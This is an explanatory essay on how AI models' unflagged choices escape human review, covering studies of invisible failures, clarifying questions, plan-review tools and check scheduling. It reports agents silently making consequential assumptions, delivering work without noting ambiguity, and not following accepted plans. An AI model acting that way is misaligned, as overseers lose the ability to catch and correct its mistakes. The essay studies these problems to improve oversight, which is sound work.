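Users often don't react when an AI's response goes wrong. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found at least one failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those cases the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, and the failure was plainly visible from the conversation in only 12%. In one common type of failure, the AI answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, but the answer was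 plausible enough for the conversation to continue.

The 79% overstates how much people miss. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not react in the chat, and some presumably noticed the problem and left. In longer conversations, users didn't react to 50% of the failures. The models were also old. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, largely because the test used single messages.

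Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, perhaps because programmers can test the results and are willing to complain. Most of the data on interruptions and pushback comes from programming, so it probably overstates how often people notice problems in other work.

Even this method finds only failures that a model can detect from the transcript, so it would probably miss both the one-category rule and the missing supplier column.

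A fall in complaints can therefore be misleading. Suppose an assistant makes 100 unsuitable choices in a year, and users notice 20 and report ten. The next year it makes 200, but they are harder to spot, so users notice ten and report five. Complaints have halved while unsuitable choices have doubled. To find the other 195, somebody would have to examine choices that no user had reported.

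## How the assistant's own conduct affects review

Users rarely report a choice they never saw, but the assistant could have mentioned it in its first reply. How the assistant handles the choices a request leaves open largely determines whether the manager learns of the one-category rule on day 1, on day 60 or never.

### Four ways to handle an open choice

An assistant can decide silently, decide and say so, offer options, or ask. For the one-category rule, the replies might look like this (the times are rough guesses).

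| Conduct | Reply to the manager | Cost to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Decide silently | "I've sorted the complaints into seven categories. Delivery is the largest, with 120." | Nothing now |
| Decide and say so | The same, plus "Each complaint has only one category, so a late parcel followed by a rude phone call counts as delivery. I can count both." | About 10 seconds of reading |
| Offer options | "If each complaint counts once, billing comes third. If it can count several times, customer service comes second and billing drops out of the top three. Which do you want?" | A minute or two of thought |
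| Ask | "Before I sort these, can a complaint belong to more than one category?" | A few seconds to answer, plus the interruption |

An assistant is right to decide most details, such as the order of columns, without mentioning them, because users don't want to read about them. But if it says in one sentence that it chose a rule, the manager can knowingly leave that rule in place. The manager's acceptance would then be delegated rather than undelegated, provided the manager reads the sentence.

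Options are useful when the manager wouldn't otherwise see why the choice matters. The assistant has to sort the complaints both ways before it can describe the results, but this takes it little time. A plain question is quicker to answer, but the work may have to wait for the reply. A manager who goes into a meeting could come back an hour later to find an unanswered question and no spreadsheet.

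### When a question is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant guesses wrong, *L* the time it would take to fix the mistake later and *C* the time the interruption costs. Asking saves time on average if

$$p \cdot L > C$$

This is the earlier rule for checking a proposal, but it leaves out the chance that the check misses the fault. It assumes that the user knows the answer.

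Saying so falls between guessing silently and asking. If *s* is the time needed to read the stated assumption and *r* the chance that the user reads it closely enough to object, the expected cost is

$$s + p\,[\,r\,L_{\text{now}} + (1 - r)\,L_{\text{later}}\,]$$

In the next table, a question takes the manager three minutes, including the time to get back to other work. A stated assumption takes 0.2 minutes to read, and the manager catches a wrong one half the time. Any mistake the manager misses is discovered later. All the numbers are invented.

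| Open choice | Chance of a wrong guess | Minutes to fix now / later | Decide silently | Decide and say so | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the columns | 10% | 1 / 1 | **0.1** | 0.3 | 3 |
| Severity scored from the text | 10% | 2 / 20 | 2.0 | **1.3** | 3 |
| One category per complaint | 40% | 5 / 600 | 240 | 121.2 | **3** |

The table's last three columns show the expected time in minutes, with the lowest in bold. The assistant should say nothing about the columns, mention the severity score and ask about the one-category rule.

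The harder a mistake is to undo, the surer the assistant has to be before it goes ahead without asking. Switching from departments to causes took 40 minutes on day 1, and asking a question takes three minutes, so the assistant should ask unless it is at least 92.5% sure that departments are right. If the mistake would surface only on day 60, when the switch takes 39.5 hours, the assistant should ask unless it is about 99.9% sure.

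Sometimes an assistant can make a mistake easier to undo instead of asking first. Suppose it is cleaning up a manager's spreadsheet of complaints, and there is a 20% chance that the manager wants to keep the apparent duplicates. If the assistant deletes them and recovery takes four hours, the expected loss is 48 minutes, so asking is worthwhile. If it moves them to a second sheet and putting them back takes five minutes, the expected loss is one minute, so it can go ahead. It should still mention the second sheet, because the manager won't restore the complaints without knowing they were moved.

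### When the assistant misjudges its own uncertainty

The assistant has to supply the rule's value for *p*. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a model to rate, from 0 to 1, how much a request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the model must ask the user for clarification.

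This works only as well as the rating. If the assistant puts the chance of a wrong guess about the one-category rule at 0.4% instead of 40%, it calculates an expected loss of 2.4 minutes instead of four hours and goes ahead. If the assistant doesn't notice a choice at all, *p* is in effect zero, so it won't ask, however large *L* is. Often the user hasn't noticed these choices either.

The assistant also has to guess *L*, which can depend on things it can't know, such as a courier contract the shop will sign next month.

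An assistant might do better by testing whether a choice matters than by rating its own doubt. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that generates programs under alternative answers to a possible question and checks whether they behave differently. On a test of clarification in programming, the method balanced finding necessary questions and avoiding needless ones better than the methods it was compared with, across four agents built on models including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. With the complaints, the assistant could similarly count them under both rules, find that the top three changes, and ask which rule to use. It would still have to think of the alternative rule itself.

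### What developers tell their models to do

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives much the same rule in words (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant should weigh how serious a wrong assumption would be against the inconvenience of asking. Before asking, it should try to fill the gap from context, files or the web. It should usually attempt the task and mention what would improve the answer, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

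OpenAI's examples show when the assistant should make assumptions and when it should check with the user first. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York, answer, and offer to cover a different Rochester. If a user asks for a Valentine's card for her husband, it should first find out something about him, because a generic card wouldn't help much. Before booking a trip to London, it should list its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and ask once for corrections.

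Agents also need an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when they must pause. They may take steps that the request logically requires if they first say what they will do, but they must get confirmation for anything the request doesn't clearly imply. For example, an assistant helping someone through a conflict with a colleague must never message the colleague on its own initiative. An assistant may push back against a user's choice but should respect the final decision.

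These instructions don't fully settle whether an assistant should raise the one-category rule with the user. Sorting complaints requires some rule about how many categories each can have, but it doesn't have to be this one. An assistant could therefore treat the rule as a necessary step that needs no approval, or as a consequential assumption that it should raise. The general advice to weigh the downsides favors raising it.

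OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits. The notes don't mention any changes to the guidance on assumptions and scope.

Anthropic's guidance relies more on judgment about what the user wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and respect standards that users wouldn't think to state, such as staying in the programming language they already use. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This is a useful model for the complaints, where an assistant could report that many mention online changes without reorganizing the spreadsheet around those changes.

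Under its constitution, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and the right of companies that build on Claude to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

Both documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

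### How often chat assistants ask or defer

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors they consider supportive of human agency, meaning people's capacity to shape their own future. One AI model wrote 500 queries for each behavior, and another scored each reply by deducting points from ten. In the test of clarifying questions, every query lacked crucial information, and a reply lost four points if its questions missed the most important gap.

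The average score was 24.2%, and 12 older models scored under 10%. Four of the newest models at the time (GPT-5, GPT-5 Thinking, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62.2% and 81.4%, so asking seems to have become much more common during 2025. But small changes to a query can make a model ask less often. A late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, but its score fell after almost any addition to the query, even a word limit.

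A higher score isn't always better for the user. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may know their request is vague and prefer a good guess to a question, and they advise against trying to maximize the scores.

Another test measured whether models leave important decisions to the user. A simulated user asked the model to make a major life decision, such as which job to take, and promised to act on the answer. Average scores ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. Scores also differed widely within one company, with OpenAI's o3 at 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 at 3.5%. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action.

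The test treats handing the decision back as the better response, on the assumption that people shouldn't rely on a brief exchange with an AI for something so consequential. But the users in these queries knowingly asked the model to choose for them. An assistant that refuses may protect them from a bad decision, or it may override their choice to delegate. Much less is at stake in the complaint categories, so a recommendation with reasons would probably help the manager more than a refusal to choose.

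The AI judge agreed moderately well with people's average marks (0.583 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual people agreed less with the average of the others (0.320), which suggests that the behaviors are hard to judge. Every test was a single exchange, so the scores don't measure what happens over a long task.

### Agents that guess the goal

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether data-science agents notice that a request is ambiguous. One task was originally to predict the number of bikes hired, recorded in a column called "count". The researchers renamed the column "val_1", added a plausible false target called "val_2", and changed the request to "predict value". Nothing in the task then showed which column the user meant.

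Across 51 such tasks, five agents predicted the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time. Choosing by coin toss would usually give error rates between 36% and 64%, so the agents' rates mostly reflect how the researchers built the tasks. More importantly, the agents delivered working models without ever flagging the ambiguity. The test's instructions didn't invite questions, but they didn't prevent agents from noting their assumptions.

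In another version, agents could ask one question of up to 50 words before they began modeling. Getting the answer recovered much of the lost performance, so the agents could use the information, but they were poor at recognizing when they needed it. When prompts encouraged questions, they asked about clear tasks too, and when prompts discouraged questions, they guessed silently on ambiguous ones. In terms of the earlier measures for human reviewers, the prompts seem to have shifted the agents' threshold for asking without making them much better at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones.

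Training may improve an agent's ability to judge when to ask for clarification. Agents trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. Agents using some other methods asked about as often but were considerably worse at judging whether to ask, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to whether it asks the right ones.

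Some tests instruct the agent to ask for clarification. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has coding agents question a simulated client before building software, and *ClarEval* (2026) instructs them not to guess when a request is unclear. Such tests can show how well an agent asks questions when told to, but not whether it would ask without being told.

### The best time to ask

A clarifying question becomes less useful as the work proceeds, because more of the work already depends on the assistant's guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

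Gulati and colleagues measured the effect by removing information from tasks and supplying it at set points during the work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that normally took 6 to 20 actions.

| When the missing information arrived | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
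| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal kept nearly all its value 10% of the way through a task, which is the first action or two in tasks this short. By 70%, it no longer helped. Information about the data source lost value more gradually, partly because agents could find some of it themselves. The samples were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

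When the agents could choose whether and when to ask, none reliably asked early enough. On a separate set of office tasks with missing information, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked halfway through. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier. That seems harsh because every task had something missing, though in some tasks the gap did no harm. All three models are about a year old.

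In these experiments, the missing information was always correct and arrived immediately. A real manager may answer a day later, or may not have decided whether a complaint can have two categories. So the studies probably overstate how much asking a question helps in ordinary work.

### Why Claude Code stops

Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches. The table lists the other common reasons, from Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns.

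| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude asked the user to decide something in about 59% of its stops (35%, 13% and 11%). It offered options nearly three times as often as it asked what a request meant, perhaps because a coding agent has usually read the code by then and can describe specific alternatives. Anthropic notes that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan before starting, may also affect when it stops.

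These figures cover only the choices Claude raised, so they can't show how many others it made without telling the user, or whether it raised the important ones. An agent could offer two ways to store a customer's address and never mention that it had decided to keep the address forever.

### When questions and disclosures backfire

If the assistant asked about all nine choices in the complaints example, at three minutes each, the manager would spend 27 minutes on questions and might start answering "whatever you think" long before the ninth. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations for trivial actions can teach users to confirm everything automatically, and Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. The ask-or-proceed rule treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for this effect. A question about column order uses up attention that the manager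 may need for the one-category rule.

Getting a careless answer can also be worse than not asking, because the manager is then on record as having approved the rule. Anyone who reads the conversation later will assume the manager thought it through.

Stating assumptions instead of asking seems to avoid this, but users may not read a long list. In the calculation above, the manager had a 50% chance of catching a wrong assumption about the one-category rule, which reduced the expected time lost from 240 minutes to about 121. If the same sentence were item 14 in a list of 20 and the chance fell to 5%, the expected time lost would be about 228 minutes, only slightly less than if the assistant had said nothing. A short note on the assumptions most likely to change the result is therefore more useful than a complete list. The assistant could keep the complete list in a separate file.

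Offering options can steer the user too. If the assistant marks one as recommended, that option becomes the easiest to choose, and the recommendation may anchor even a manager who thinks it over. Leaving out the recommendation might not help much, since just seeing the AI's suggestions caused most of the shift in the labelling experiment described earlier. The user also doesn't see the alternatives the assistant left out. A manager who carefully decides whether each complaint should get one category or several has still accepted sorting by department without reviewing it.

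But the assistant should sometimes share its view. If it has found that half the delivery complaints also mention a rude phone call, the manager needs to know that to choose well. The assistant could report the finding, explain what follows from each option, and offer a recommendation if the manager asks for one.

For a request as vague as "make sense of these", one question about purpose may help more than nine about details. If the assistant asks what the manager wants to decide and the answer is "which supplier to drop", the assistant knows to include a supplier column in the spreadsheet, and sorting by department no longer seems the obvious choice. The question gives the manager no options to anchor on, and it asks for the kind of information that lost its value fastest in the study by Gulati and colleagues. Managers who don't yet know what they want to decide may learn more from seeing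 the same complaints sorted two ways.

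## Prompts and interfaces that make people examine a proposal

A question from the assistant helps only if the manager thinks before answering it. Some designers therefore add a step to the interface that makes users think about a proposal before they can go on. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, an idea that comes from medicine and aviation. For example, a hospital might require doctors to name a second possible diagnosis before they settle on one.

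In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions on people making decisions with AI recommendations. According to a summary by Ghosh and colleagues, the forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. That is a practical problem because people switch off steps that annoy them, as many Claude Code users do with permission prompts.

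Each of those recommendations was a single answer. A plan has several steps, so a forcing function for plans also has to get people to think about the right step.

### What participants saw

Ghosh and colleagues tested two forcing functions in their experiment with errors planted in AI-written plans. Of the 214 participants, 45 had to identify an assumption behind the plan, 50 had to imagine one of its steps failing or changing, and 59 did both. The other 60, the control group, only clicked "Proceed".

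In the task about the productivity app, participants saw more than 80 short user reviews. Some were glowing, but many complained about notes that didn't sync or reminders that vanished. Clicking "AI Assist Me" produced a six-step plan and then a draft report. The error planted in the plan was step 5, "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements." The draft followed this step and described a "largely positive user experience".

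Participants rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready. Then they got one of these prompts, or both:

- **Assumptions:** Participants opened at least one step of their choice and selected the assumptions behind it. For step 5, they could select that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence and matters most, that a balanced view is more persuasive, or "Other", with space to type.
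- **What-if:** Participants picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. They could answer "No impact".

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback. Ghosh and colleagues counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the seeded error or, for a sound plan, reported no error.

The assumptions prompt made people think, but it also gave them hints, because some of its options came close to naming the error, such as the one about highlighting positives. In another task, the plan for summarizing a council meeting left out the action items, and one option for the plan's last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness."

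GPT-4o wrote these options, and an assistant would presumably have to write them in ordinary use too. That could work well for the complaints. One option for the app reviews, "Frequency of mention indicates relative importance to users", is the same assumption that keeps the burning chargers out of the manager's top three. The assistant could also list "each complaint belongs in one category", but only if it recognized this as an assumption.

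### Did naming assumptions help?

Overreliance was lowest among people who named assumptions and highest among those who got only the what-if prompt. This difference was statistically significant, and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group, which got no prompt. The gap may therefore exist because the what-if prompt increased overreliance, rather than because naming assumptions reduced it.

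But the control group also had to write feedback, and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. They probably looked more carefully than a manager who reads a plan in a chat window and types "go ahead", so the assumptions prompt might help more in ordinary use.

These significance tests treat each answer as if it came from a different person, although each person did five tasks. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks. Its results reverse those of the significance tests.

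| Group | Accurate feedback according to the model | If the model's outcome was coded backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 58% | 42% |

In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both prompts, the control group and the what-if group. The model gives the reverse order. Its odds ratio for the assumptions group compared with the control group is 0.45, which at face value means that naming assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half.

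A coding mistake seems the most likely explanation, with 1 standing for wrong feedback instead of right. The results for the tasks are also reversed. In the raw data, people gave less accurate feedback on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, but the model shows the opposite. Ghosh and colleagues also take the low figure for the assumptions group to mean that its members made fewer mistakes, which makes sense only if the model was predicting mistakes.

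If so, the right-hand column applies, and naming assumptions beat no prompt by 67% to 48% (p = 0.002). But the appendix gives p = 0.33 for the same comparison after a correction for multiple tests. That correction should have raised 0.002 only to about 0.01, so reversing the coding doesn't explain all the inconsistencies. The assumptions prompt probably works better than the what-if prompt, but someone would need to rerun the analysis to establish whether it works better than no prompt.

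### Effort and preference

The prompts don't seem to have added much work. The four groups reported similar workloads overall, though people found naming assumptions alone less demanding than answering both prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that users perceived the what-if prompt as more helpful. Helpfulness ratings were highest among people who got both prompts and did not differ significantly between the two groups that got only one. Getting both prompts didn't measurably improve people's feedback, so how helpful users find a prompt is a poor guide to whether it works.

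Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Six preferred the assumptions prompt and four the what-if prompt. Five of the 12 had started with the draft rather than the plan. Both prompts led people to return to plan steps and source material they had skipped. One participant had skimmed the draft without knowing how to start checking it. After seeing the assumptions prompt, this person noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source.

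The what-if prompt was meant to make people work through the consequences of a change, but many just checked whether the plan was logical. One said that the prompt "interrupted my thought process". The interviewees repeated the same tasks with each prompt, though, so what they noticed later may partly reflect having seen the plan before.

### Marking what deserves attention

The assumptions prompt let participants choose which step to examine, so they could easily choose one that didn't matter. Waypoint, a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, marks the parts most worth checking.

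Its developers first interviewed 10 software practitioners. Six said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. This was often a reasonable way to save time, because they expected to inspect the code later or knew they could undo it. But one lost 30 minutes during deployment because of a section they had skipped. Another described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki. Like the assistant that left out the supplier column, the agent lacked a fact, and nothing in the plan showed that it was missing.

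*Waypoint* describes a tool of the same name that makes the agent list what it inspected and what it couldn't reach. The agent labels each important assumption as supported by something in the code, a named outside source, a planned test or nothing. Waypoint highlights unusual decisions and hides details that only the agent needs. The agent also rereads its draft to find assumptions it used but didn't state.

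A plan for the complaints might include these entries:

- **Could not check:** what the manager wants to decide with the results.
- **Assumption (unsupported):** each complaint is about one problem. If this is false, the counts for some categories will be too low.
- **Decision:** sort by department. Rejected alternative: sort by cause.

The manager could comment on any of these, edit them, reject an assumption or add a test that the finished work has to pass. Any assumption the manager didn't reject counted as accepted. Waypoint's developers chose this rule because they feared that users would click through a series of required confirmations automatically. One of their interviewees said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Waypoint guides users' attention, but they can still accept a plan without reading it.

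### Readier to accept, but are the plans better?

Waypoint's developers then ran a comparison with 16 people (ten working developers, four students and two researchers). Each planned two features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, one with Waypoint and the other with the planning mode built into Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

With Waypoint, more of participants' requests were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer about how the plan was presented. Participants felt more in control and more ready to accept the agent's plan. They also took longer to review and revise it.

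Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans in fresh copies of the program, and the researchers traced the participants' requests into the resulting code. This check is useful because agents don't always follow accepted plans. One of the practitioners interviewed earlier had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then omit them. But tracing requests doesn't show whether the participants asked for the right things. In their abstract, Waypoint's developers claim greater control and more specific feedback, but they don't claim better software.

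The participants may have been more willing to accept the plans because their revisions had improved them. Asking for a test seems more likely to improve a plan than asking for a tidier layout. But working through a list of assumptions can make people feel that they have checked a plan thoroughly, even if the list omits the assumption that matters. Waypoint's developers cite evidence that the plans people prefer are not reliably the ones that help them.

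Seeded errors could help separate these explanations. In an invented example, people accept 80% of sound plans and 50% of bad ones with an ordinary planning mode, and 90% and 67% with a new tool. They have become readier to accept plans, but

$$z(0.80) - z(0.50) \approx z(0.90) - z(0.67) \approx 0.84$$

so they are no better at telling sound plans from bad ones. The participants in the Waypoint comparison reviewed whatever plans their agents wrote, with no seeded errors, so their greater readiness is weak evidence that they had become better judges.

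### Learning which actions to raise

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to stop and ask. The researchers first surveyed 21 engineers who used coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but few wanted constant interruptions. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

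Hedwig first applies fixed rules, such as never writing to a particular folder. It then scores each remaining action using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{13}x_{13})}}$$

The 13 values of *x* describe the action, including the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Each *w* is the weight of one feature, and *b* is a constant. If the score is high, the action goes ahead silently. If it is in the middle, the action goes ahead and appears in a short summary. If it is low, Hedwig requests approval first. The weights change after each of the developer's decisions, so three refusals for one file will make Hedwig more likely to request approval for similar changes, while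 five approvals for another will make it request approval less often there.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two simulated developers, one cautious and one permissive. They gave it 20 invented past decisions for each developer and replayed the decisions three times. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged which of 11 changes to a program each developer would need to see. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same preferences in the form of written rules.

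| Simulated developer | Check-ins needed | Check-ins by Hedwig | Check-ins by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig caught more of the changes that the cautious developer would have wanted to see, but it interrupted the permissive developer unnecessarily. The test is small and measures whether an agent asks when an AI judge thinks it should. It doesn't show whether a person would have spotted a fault when asked.

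Learning from approvals also risks mistaking fatigue for a preference, as Salerno and colleagues warned. In the test, Hedwig inferred that developers wanted fewer check-ins if they had approved at least 90% of actions. The average Claude Code user, who approves about 97% of permission prompts, would meet that threshold. Hedwig reduces this risk somewhat by also recording how carefully developers review changes and letting them withdraw permissions.

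Another problem is that a small change can have large consequences. In a script that sorts complaints, the one-category rule might be a single line in an unimportant file, so it would probably get a high score. Hedwig's language model can also stop on its own when it detects a significant design choice, which seems a more promising way to catch the rule.

### How often an agent should stop

In some long tasks, any step could go wrong, so the main question is how often to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed eight people using agents for tasks such as booking a hotel or editing an image. They usually checked the final result. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

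Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and the agent will next stop after step *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\,\big[D_m + C_m + R_m + V(m-1)\big]$$

Here $t_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time one check takes, $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that all the steps since *i* are right, and $P_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step *m*. If there is an error, the user takes time $D_m$ to find it and $C_m$ to explain the correction, and the agent takes $R_m$ to redo steps *m* to *j*. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*. The method works backward from the end of the task to find the *j* with the lowest *T*, which is the best place for the next check.

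One test task was an eight-step shopping trip. Each step took the agent 20 seconds and had an 87.5% chance of being right, so the chance of getting all eight right was 34% (0.875⁸). If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake is at step 7, the agent has to redo two steps either way, and the early check saves only some of the time spent looking for the mistake.

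Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The agents made errors based on real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with the model's schedule, a drop of about 13.5%. The schedule reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so they might have liked any reasonable schedule.

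The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model's best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was at most 70% likely to be right. The number of checks fell rapidly above 80% accuracy, and at 99% only the final check remained. The model accounts only for time, however, and Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is.

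The model also assumes that users recognize an error whenever they check. In the eight-person study, users missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was sometimes unclear what counted as an error. For example, an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport. Errors in complaint categories are also less clear-cut than a missing item in a shopping cart.

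A check can lose its benefit if users miss most mistakes. In the shopping example, the check after step 4 saves 80 seconds of redone work if the user notices the mistake at step 2. If users caught only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the check would save about 11 seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues assume that one confirmation takes ten seconds in their image-editing simulation, so a check of that length would save barely more time than it takes, even when there was an early mistake to find.

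### Effort, selection and timing

The approaches address different problems, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

| Approach | What it adds | Tested against known errors? | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about a plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | Effort, plus hints in the assumptions prompt | Yes, seeded errors in plans | 214 people, about an hour each |
| Waypoint | Selection of what to look at | No, but agents carried out the plans | 16 people, about 70 minutes each |
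| Hedwig | Selection of which actions to raise | No | Simulated developers |
| Scheduled checks (Zhou and colleagues) | Timing | Yes, errors based on real failures | 48 people, about 15 minutes each |

Well-timed checks and clearly marked assumptions could work better together, because a manager asked to check a proposal may not know what to look for and may never read the marked assumptions without being stopped. For the complaints, the assistant could stop once, before labelling anything. A check saves the most work then, because unsuitable categories are an error at the very start. The assistant could show the two or three assumptions most likely to change the result and require an answer to one of them, such as whether a complaint can have two categories. None of these studies tested such a combination, and more steps may not be better, since two prompts did not measurably beat one in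 the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues.

All of this still depends on the AI identifying its own choices. If it misses the one-category rule, the manager will review a neat list of assumptions that omits the rule, and may then be more confident in the plan than before.

None of the four studies followed people over weeks of use. This is a serious gap, since a prompt may work partly because it is new. Anthropic's testers, for example, missed more dangerous commands later in a session. By the fiftieth plan, users might answer a question about assumptions by ticking the first option, or they might do better if the questions had taught them what to look for. The gap matters even more for Hedwig because its behavior changes as approvals accumulate.

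A longer study could give developers one of these tools for their normal work, insert occasional harmless errors into the proposals, and compare how many the developers catch in the first and eighth weeks. It should also count how many sound proposals they reject and how many developers turn the tool off.
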